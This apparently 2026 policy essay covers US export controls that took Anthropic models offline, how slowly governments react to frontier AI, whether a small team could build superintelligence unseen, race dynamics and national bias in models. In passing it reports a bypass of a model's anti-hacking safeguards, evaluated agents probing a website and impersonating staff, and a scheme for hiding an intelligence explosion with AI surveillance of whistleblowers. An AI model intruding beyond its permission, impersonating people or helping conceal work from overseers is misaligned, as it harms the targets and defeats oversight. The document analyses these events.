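The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards against its use in hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards and told the company. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Bessent.

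The next day the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models, then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening, about five hours after the formal letter arrived. It objected that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that other companies' models could do the same things.

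Jassy's call was the immediate trigger, but the government was already uneasy. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been urging emergency controls before Fable's release, after Anthropic added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so danger may not have been its only concern.

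The legal basis for the controls was new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had long advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown also reports that one of Anthropic's customers sued. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and another developer limited its own release at the government's request. The controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

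The US government could therefore remove a leading model from the market in an evening without a new law, but it was much less able to find out what was wrong with a model. Officials relied on Anthropic's account and then on a chance remark by the head of another company.

### The White House Accord and the dispute over code-breaking

Officials received more warnings that summer. In June, allied intelligence agencies warned that attacks using the newest AI were months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In September, OpenAI classed the hacking ability of its upcoming Astra model as "critical" and planned to limit the strongest functions to trusted testers at first, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). AI models had also begun entering outside computer systems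 without permission (discussed in a later section).

On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the Accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

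In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google also privately told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

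On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The same day, it joined other agencies in denying any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how serious the danger was while cryptocurrency prices plunged. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that unreleased models had helped both companies find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the government and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected.

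Accounts differ on whether the government asked them to stop. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, that it is unclear whether all of them did, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the results. The joint statement mentions no pause and argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) writes that the NSA has since disputed the reports. A request to pause one line of research would be compatible with a denial that the agency is slowing AI in general, but nobody has published the request.

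The companies are also withholding their methods, as American physicists did in 1940. Georgy Flyorov had to infer the physicists' secret from missing journal articles, but a foreign intelligence service in December 2026 could learn from a press release which two companies held the new one.

### How long governments took

Each estimate covers the period from when experts at a laboratory recognised the problem to the first substantial public measure. If the date of recognition is unknown, the period starts when the evidence became public.

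| Milestone | Start | Government measure | Lag | What made officials act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent text generators | OpenAI withholds GPT-2, February 2019 | US voluntary commitments, July 2023 | 53 months (8 after ChatGPT) | A public product |
| A strong Chinese rival | DeepSeek publishes V3, December 2024 | US restricts another Nvidia chip, April 2025 | Under 4 months | A public product, at least in part |
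| Expert-level hacking | Anthropic uses Mythos Preview internally, February 2026 | Executive order, June 2026 | 14 weeks | A warning from the laboratory |
| Weaknesses in encryption | Private talks, summer 2026 | Public warning, December 2026 | 3–6 months | Warnings from laboratories |

The first figure is the most debatable. GPT-2 was far less dangerous than its makers feared, so governments that ignored it in 2019 were arguably right, and eight months is the fairer measure. The US government was already restricting chip sales to China before DeepSeek appeared, so it might have acted in April 2025 anyway. For encryption, the true lag could be longer than the one in the table, because the companies have declined to publish exact discovery dates. However, officials were acting in private well before December.

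The lag before governments notice a laboratory's work has probably shortened since 2019, mainly because laboratories now brief officials directly. This does not guarantee that officials have enough time to act. In the 14 weeks between the first wide internal use of Mythos Preview and the executive order, Anthropic chose who would receive the model and on what terms.

### What governments still cannot see

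Laboratories use their strongest models themselves before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. A model can write code, do research or damage a company's systems even if it has no outside customers. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview, and notes in the system card that its safety policy did not require this. The June order lets developers consult the government about models still under development, but does not require them to.

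State law goes a little further. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries give the state a company's own judgement of a hidden model, but no access to it. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. The Accord's six signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, but auditors can check only the companies that have hired them.

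DeepSeek's V3 model would also have fallen below the thresholds. It used 37 billion of its parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many harmless models.

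People can examine a model and still misunderstand it. Anthropic admits in the system card that late in testing it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate Mythos Preview. An inspector who examined the model a week earlier might have been wrongly reassured.

The public may underestimate how much the US government sees. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than is publicly known and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, an arrangement he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". If so, officials have more control than the published rules suggest, though outsiders cannot judge how well they use it. Other governments see much less. After the April announcement, foreign officials asked for access to Mythos to protect their own systems, while an American company and the US administration were deciding who would get it.

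### Did governments miss the danger or choose to wait?

There is a good case that private groups reached dangerous capability first. Anthropic had a model that could find flaws in every major operating system before any government is known to have had one, and private researchers discovered the weaknesses in encryption. Companies chose what to test, what to withhold and when to tell officials. An intelligence agency might have kept a similar system secret, so outsiders cannot be sure that private groups were first. Still, the NSA's reported alarm at the laboratories' progress on encryption makes it less likely that the agency was far ahead of them.

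The case that states chose to wait is at least as strong. DeepMind and OpenAI declared their goals from the start. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. California's governor vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule in 2025, and in May 2026 he postponed a voluntary scheme because it might slow American companies. Both men had heard the warnings and decided that the drawbacks of regulation were too great. The export controls show that the US government could act within a day when it wanted to.

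Governments had plausible reasons to wait. GPT-2 had been a false alarm, rules written for it would have fitted later models badly, and a government that restrained its own companies could not count on China to do the same. But waiting left officials dependent on the companies for information. The clearest warnings came from companies that wanted customers, investors or official goodwill, and a group that wanted none of these would have had little reason to tell officials anything.

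## Whether a much smaller team could do it unseen

A group with no customers or investors could keep quiet about its work, but it would still need computing power. Frontier laboratories use hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which a small group would find hard to hide or pay for. It could manage without them only if there were a much cheaper way to build advanced AI.

### A brain in a box in a basement

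In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, defends a scenario that most AI safety researchers have abandoned. In this scenario, known as "brain in a box in a basement", a small team with little hardware builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent so quickly (a jump known in slang as "foom") that nobody outside the team has time to react.

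Byrnes's premise is that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will never become superintelligent. He thinks they get almost all their power from imitating human writing, so human knowledge limits how capable they can become. He doesn't argue for this in the essay, and he admits that readers who disagree may find his conclusions as strange as his premise.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different method that nobody has found yet. He cites the human brain as evidence that one exists. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, and people with the same basic brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it.

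The new method would also need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming chip could train a system to human level, with less than a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year with about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²², or one five-thousandth of the threshold in California's AI law. Ten Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could do that many calculations in a little over three weeks. Thousands of universities and companies could afford ten H100s.

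Finally, Byrnes thinks that once the method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 more person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, AI systems do millions of person-years of research to make the same advance. Byrnes compares his method to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from scratch. It is hard to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but making it far better than any human then takes little extra work.

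If this is right, officials would have almost nothing to notice. Until shortly before the end, the method would perform worse than ordinary chatbots and interest only a few specialists. The team would need little money, so it would have no reason to launch a product. It might not even hide its work. Byrnes worries most about researchers who publish their small experiments openly, as physicists did with fission in early 1939, and he thinks no government is likely to regulate them.

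### How well the scenario stands up

The premise that language models can't go beyond existing human knowledge looks weaker than it did in 2025. By August 2026, 6% of new mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, according to *Data Insights*, a series by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Models have also found weaknesses in encryption that human experts had missed. But Byrnes's test was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, and no model is close to passing it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a test from November 2026 in which six models, two of them the best available, attempted the group's own office tasks. None met the standard the group expects of an employee.

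Even if Byrnes is right about language models, their successor might still arrive gradually and need a lot of computing. In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, a commenter named Ryan argues that an inefficient version of the new method would arrive before an efficient one. A large laboratory with a huge data centre could make the inefficient version work, so it would probably automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Ryan also points out that language models took years of work to reach their present level, even though their core is simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide. Programs took many years to go from ordinary to champion level at chess and Go. Ryan estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computing to become strongly superhuman as it did to match a skilled human.

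Another commenter argues that evolution works by small steps, each useful by itself, so the brain's method is probably a collection of separate inventions, and researchers who found half of them would have something that half worked. Byrnes replies that half a brain-like system would do nothing a chatbot couldn't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the system was nearly finished. A third commenter supports him with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually, but somebody copying one piece by piece might see nothing move until the last piece was in place.

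This is the main point of disagreement, and nobody can test it before the method exists. History favors Ryan's side, because most technologies with large profits at stake have improved gradually. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in such cases and offers the nuclear chain reaction as an arguable exception. But building a bomb also took enormous factories, and Byrnes's scenario requires a discovery as important as fission that needs nothing equivalent to those factories.

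He puts the arrival of the new method at "probably 5 to 25 years" and says that nobody knows. Some critics think even that is too soon. They argue that if language models turn out to be a dead end, we lose the main reason to expect superintelligence soon, and that neuroscientists have looked for the brain's method for decades without finding it. Ryan disagrees in part. He estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that a training run of that size costs about $200,000 now and will cost about $30,000 in five years. For the first time, researchers can afford many experiments of that size.

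### Bostrom on small projects and the governments watching them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the same possibility in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), before modern language models existed. He thought the size of the winning project would depend on the technology. Copying a human brain in software would take a large organisation with many kinds of expertise and equipment. For AI programmed directly, he did not rule out that a small group or even a lone programmer could succeed by adding the last missing idea to decades of other people's work.

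Bostrom expected governments to take over any project on their territory that they thought was close to success. A powerful state might also try to steal or destroy a foreign project. These responses depend on officials recognising the project in time, and he noted that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard. A project that needed only ordinary computers would be difficult to find, especially if its staff appeared to be writing normal software. He suggested watching people instead, since anyone capable of building such a system would probably have a degree, publications or a history of discussing the subject online. This might work against a handful of well-known experts, but would be much less useful if, as Byrnes expects, tens of thousands of groups could use the method once it became known.

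How much a small team could gain from surprise depends on how fast its system improves. Bostrom described that speed as the effort going into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Many people who expect rapid progress in language models think the resistance is high but automated researchers will supply even more effort. Byrnes thinks the right method would meet very little resistance, so a few people would be enough.

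If the process takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before a second one starts, and may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy the leader. Byrnes puts the upper limit at two years. In late 2026 Epoch AI found that models with public weights were only six to seven months behind the best private models at hacking, so if a team took two years and its ideas got out early, others might well have caught up by the end.

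### What a large project cannot hide

So far, every leading model has depended on large quantities of chips, electricity, money and skilled labour, and all four leave traces.

Epoch AI measures data centres by the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing power. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre had the equivalent of 100,000. By late May 2026 the record was about 760,000, and it has doubled every seven months on average. DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 370 times fewer chips than that. Distance and politics have not kept large data centres secret either. Epoch, a private organisation with no spies, estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

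Electricity use is just as noticeable. In November 2026 the largest site by power, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 that San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains how outsiders estimate such figures. Researchers find a site through company announcements, building permits, news reports or social media, then estimate its power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs. About 80% of the time, Epoch's estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

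Money may be the hardest of the four for a small group to find. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive single training run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. The final run is only a small part of the bill. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments and other work, such as generating training data. A group trying to get ahead of everyone would have to pay for its own failed experiments, but could learn from other people's if it were content to follow.

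Skilled staff are the least visible of the four, because laboratories need few of them. In May 2026 Anthropic had about 70 employees for every billion dollars of revenue, and OpenAI had about 150. But good researchers are expensive. Epoch estimates that research staff accounted for between 29% and 49% of development costs for models of GPT-4's generation. Researchers also know one another, and colleagues would notice if 50 of the best stopped publishing and changing jobs.

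These figures describe the frontier, and a project somewhat behind it would be much easier to miss. Epoch admits it has trouble finding sites that use less than 100 megawatts. Judging by its figures for the largest sites, 100 megawatts of current chips would equal roughly 100,000 H100s, as many as the biggest AI data centre had in September 2024. Running at a typical 40% of their top speed, those chips could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in about a month.

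Such a site would cost nearly $4 billion, far too much for a basement project. But a group could rent chips instead. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 H100s would cost about $140 million for a month, which a hedge fund or a billionaire could pay. There are plenty of chips to rent, since, according to Epoch AI, the five best-equipped laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The company renting out the chips would know it had a very large customer, but not necessarily what the customer was training. Large training runs are also becoming too common to stand out. Epoch expects about 30 publicly known models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

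### What is lowering the barrier

Better methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost of training a model, while other improvements reduce the cost of using an existing one. People often quote the savings on use, which are usually much larger, as if they were savings on training.

| Quantity | Change per year | Effect on a small group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing needed to train a model of fixed ability | Falls about 3-fold; perhaps 20-fold for abilities that others already have | Can recreate older models cheaply |
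| Chip performance per dollar | Rises about 37% | Can recreate older models cheaply |
| Price of using a model of fixed ability | Falls about 10-fold; estimates range from 3-fold to 1,000-fold | Gets cheap labour once it has a model |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | Rises about 2.4-fold (average since 2016) | Falls further behind the frontier |

Figures for the cost of using a model come mostly from price lists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022. By March 2025 a better model cost $0.04, a 500-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews estimates of the yearly drop, which range from about threefold to 1,000-fold depending on the task and the level of ability. This does not mean that anyone could train a model 500 times more cheaply. Part of the drop in price reflects cheaper hardware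 and competition between sellers.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) collects three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed for training. They imply that it halves every six to eight months. Byrnes remarks on how closely the estimates agree, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because the one from *The Price of Progress* is based on what companies charge for using models.

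A small group might also gain less than average from better training methods. Earlier researchers had estimated that such methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations of that period at small scale and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the improvement seems to come from methods that help only in very large training runs, which a small group could not carry out.

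The computing needed to recreate an ability that somebody else has already demonstrated may be falling faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, estimates that it falls about 20-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 200. The high figures may be largely due to a few models, such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers probably used far more computing than they needed, so later models could easily be more efficient.

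The technology site Tech Jack Solutions attributes the 37% figure for chips to Epoch. Combined with a threefold yearly saving from better methods, it would make training a model of fixed ability roughly four times cheaper each year. A $500 million training run would then cost $5 million after a little over three years, or after less than a year and a half at MIRI's 20-fold rate. If the trends last, a small company could afford to recreate today's best models before the end of the decade. By then, however, the leading laboratories would have more advanced models, and governments would have had years to study what today's models can do. Cheaper training makes it likely that small groups will eventually have dangerous AI, but it does much less to help one of them build it first.

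A group that downloads a model with open weights doesn't need to train its own, so it could spend its whole budget on improving that model. Epoch's review of 2025 found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer chip were a year or less behind the frontier. The falling price of running models matters most in this case, because the group could use many copies as researchers or programmers. However, governments can download and test the same model, so only the group's own improvements would come as a surprise.

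A thief could copy a laboratory's newest model without waiting for a public release. The most capable thief would be a foreign intelligence service, and the theft would let it catch up with the laboratory but not overtake it. The hidden team is also vulnerable to theft. A dozen researchers working in secret cannot ask a government to protect their work, and they might not notice if someone copied it.

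### Whether AI workers could keep the secret

Large secret projects leak because many people know about them. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company could avoid this by replacing most of those people with AI. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research, each generation improves on the last, and abilities rise very quickly. The essay describes how a company might hide one even without government security. Managers would first move junior researchers to other work, to avoid a suspicious wave of departures. A few senior scientists would then direct thousands of AI workers. Other AI systems would monitor the remaining employees' computers and identify likely whistleblowers, and each team would see only part of the project.

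AI workers suit a secret project because they cannot leave the workplace. A company can record everything they read and write, question them as harshly as it likes and erase their memories afterwards. Treating human scientists this way would be expensive and would ruin their work, even for an autocracy that wanted to do it. The company might want secrecy to avoid provoking competitors, or because it feared its own government would shut it down or take it over.

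A leak is less likely if fewer people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. A leak within the year is almost certain with 1,000 people, but the chance falls to 18% with 20. However, those 20 would understand the whole project and have the best evidence of it, so a leak from one of them would do more damage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the design of the atomic bomb.

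Outsiders would also have to believe the leak. The public has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that it might ignore an employee who posted about an intelligence explosion. One reader of the essay pointed out that a company could spread false leaks in advance so that nobody would believe a true one. A whistleblower would need documents or records of the system at work, and would do better to tell an official with the power to demand those records than to tell the public.

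AI workers can expose a secret project too. In October 2026, agents in a safety evaluation involving an outside company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. Epoch published an incident report the following month. The agents got no private data, but a similar attack could draw attention to a secret project. Its managers could cut the agents off from the internet, but that would make them somewhat less useful.

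It is also unclear whether AI can yet replace the people who leak. OpenAI researchers' spending on AI coding agents was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. This suggests that they find the agents very useful, but not that the agents can run a research programme. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up a problem and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

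Cost is the strongest objection to the idea that a small unknown team could do it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives a main estimate of $10–100 billion for an intelligence explosion, with a plausible range of $70 million to $2 trillion. A company with $10–100 billion to spend already has famous products and enormous data centres, so it could hide what its chips were doing but not its existence. The essay calls a secret explosion "somewhat unlikely". If one did happen, it would probably be easier to hide from the public than from the US government, which reportedly already examines some unreleased models.

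### A small team with a state programme behind it

Suppose a small team does find a better method, and a government learns of it and starts a programme to catch up. The team now has to choose between being careful and being first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice.

In the model, each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it dislikes the rival winning, from 0 (it does not mind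 who wins) to 1 (it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster).

Now take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by D (the paper writes Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat. It then has a chance s of seeing the rival succeed, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is worth almost s − D. Overtaking is the better choice when

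s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

If the leader's safety level is above D/e, the follower has a reason to take bigger risks and overtake it. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. At that safety level, the follower gets 0.2 from either accepting defeat or overtaking, so it has no reason to speed up. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 from accepting defeat and 0.4 from overtaking, so the race would resume.

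| Situation | D | e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The state somewhat dislikes the idea of the team winning | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The state thinks the team's victory would be as bad as a disaster | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The same state steals most of the team's method | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| The team has a very large lead over a less hostile state | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

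The team's own goodwill cannot make it safe, because e in this calculation is the follower's enmity. A group of idealists would still have to cut corners on safety if the state trailing it was frightened enough. The team could reduce the danger by convincing the state that its success would not be a threat, for example by offering to share the results. Stealing the team's work increases the danger by shrinking its lead. Byrnes's team might have a lead so large that it could take every precaution and still finish first, although he doubts that any group would use its lead so patiently.

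Knowing more about a rival can also raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average chance of disaster when each team's ability is set at random between 0 and 1. If e is 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, face a 50% chance of disaster. If all abilities are public, the chance is 67%, and with five teams it is 83%. A spy who told the state how far behind it was could therefore make a disaster more likely. In every version of the model, however, the teams know they are in a race, and a state that had never heard of the team would not be chasing it. The team might still rush because it imagined a rival, as the Allied physicists did when they raced a German bomb project that had stalled.

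The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure D or e for real organisations. The paper's stated omissions are uncertainty about rivals' abilities, different levels of hostility between teams, doubt about how safe a system is, and any gradual progress of the race. The paper also assumes that the first AI decides everything and that every precaution slows development, though some safety work makes a system more useful.

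The paper lets the follower only hurry or give up, which is its largest omission when the race is between a private team and a government. A real state could arrest the researchers, buy their company or cut off their electricity. If the team worked abroad, the state could threaten the host country or bomb the building. It could also negotiate. The paper suggests that teams might agree to be more careful than the race would otherwise allow, but each side would have to check what the other was doing, which is hardest when one of them is a small group with a few rented chips.

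## AI models built to national specifications

A government racing a private team to build advanced AI wants its own side to control the result, and foreign governments will want to know which country a new AI serves. They may have good reason to link a model to a country, such as the text it was trained on, the laws its makers obey or the army that uses it. Or they may assume that every American or Chinese company works for its government.

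### How a model comes to belong to a country

A language model first learns from vast amounts of text, and writers in different languages describe the same people and events differently. Governments can try to influence that text. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) suggests that propaganda from both sides of a conflict may get into training text and spread through the models, even into the languages of countries outside the conflict.

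The company then puts the model through post-training, where it learns from examples and ratings of good answers. This stage needs far less data than the first, and the company controls it closely, so it is a convenient place to apply a government's rules.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to its public to uphold "socialist core values" and keep their services from producing content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The rules do not cover models that the Chinese public cannot use.

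In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour. The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules because it covers only government purchases, so companies can still sell the public models that do not comply. But it does reward companies for adapting their models to whichever government is in power.

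Other governments pay for "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under their own country's control. A German consortium with federal funding designed its Teuken model to reflect European values. Sberbank, Russia's state-controlled bank, makes GigaChat, and the Abu Dhabi company G42 makes Jais, which specialises in Arabic. The American export controls of June 2026, which led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide, gave governments another reason not to depend on foreign suppliers.

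Armies also buy AI from private companies. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites these awards as evidence that the US government could acquire powerful AI from companies that remain independent of it.

They add that foreign governments may believe the ties are closer than they are. They cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers reacting to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". DeepMind belonged to an American company, but its founders had opposed military use, and AlphaGo could only play a board game. If even AlphaGo looked like American state power, a model with a Pentagon contract almost certainly will. However, Xiao's finding concerns military researchers, and China's leaders may have seen AlphaGo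 differently.

### Whether models share their makers' politics

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models in the six official languages of the United Nations to describe 3,991 politically important people. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. This indirect method was meant to resemble ordinary use. When researchers ask models directly for their opinions, the answers often change with the wording of the question.

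The clearest contrast was between Chinese companies' models answering in Chinese and American companies' models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models rated many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher. This comparison combines the effects of language and origin, but Buyl and colleagues also found differences between regions after averaging over languages.

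Answers also differed between models from the same country. Those from Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while those from xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and strong central authority. Among the Chinese models, answers from Baidu's were relatively favourable to China and Russia, while those from Alibaba's Qwen were relatively favourable to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues did not try to establish the causes of these differences, because most companies reveal too little about how they build their models. They also warned that politicians could abuse a law requiring "neutrality", because the term has no fixed meaning.

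A model's opinion of a politician may have little to do with its advice on using force. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested that advice directly. It used 400 scenarios about military crises, interventions, international agreements and alliances, with the names of real countries inserted to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. The models most willing to recommend force included Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, the only Chinese model tested, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the American company Meta. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, also American, were much more cautious.

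The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. When the only choices were force and no force, Qwen, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, India or Russia. Qwen, a Chinese model, therefore recommended force more often to the United States than to China. However, Jensen and colleagues used only English, and a single Chinese model cannot represent the country's industry.

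Studies from 2026 help explain where national differences between models come from. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models that anyone can download before and after post-training. They described to each model incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked the opposite question, so that a preference for the country named first or for the defender would cancel out.

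Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. The preference was strongest when China was compared with Japan, the United States and France, and much weaker when it was compared with Venezuela and Indonesia. Post-training made the models of all three Western companies less favourable to China, and those of three of the four Chinese companies more favourable.

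This pattern could still be luck. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would move in the same direction relative to their makers about one time in eight. In a second test that accounts for the size of the movements, the probability of such a result by chance is about 3%. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. China's AI rules alone cannot explain that difference, because all four Chinese companies are subject to them. The models tested were small enough to run on one gaming chip, and the largest models may behave differently.

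Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) found in *PowerBench* that, contrary to their expectation, a model's bias did not follow its developer's country. They tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models with requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, and varied the nationalities of the people involved. The odds that a model refused to help with a power grab were 16% lower when an American stood to lose power than when an American was trying to take it. American and Chinese models both leaned this way. The practical difference was slight, since refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points.

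A Chinese model can share Western suspicions of China. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), Chupilkin asked four models to score economic and security policies that were identical except for their stated supporter, randomly chosen from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave substantially lower scores to policies with Chinese or Russian support. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, mostly did not when it gave only a number, but it marked those policies down sharply when asked to add a short justification.

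A model's origin seems to matter far more on Taiwan's sovereignty, a subject Beijing cares about a great deal. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of 17 models on this subject in English and Chinese. Every Chinese model failed, presumably by agreeing with Beijing's claim to the island, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both languages. But 15 of the 17 models took inconsistent positions in the two languages, and several Western models did worse in Chinese, so Chinese training text may have influenced them too.

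These results suggest that a government can make companies follow its line on particular subjects without making their models loyal to it in general. A Chinese model that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan might still help a user in another country take power from a Chinese rival.

### When models play leaders

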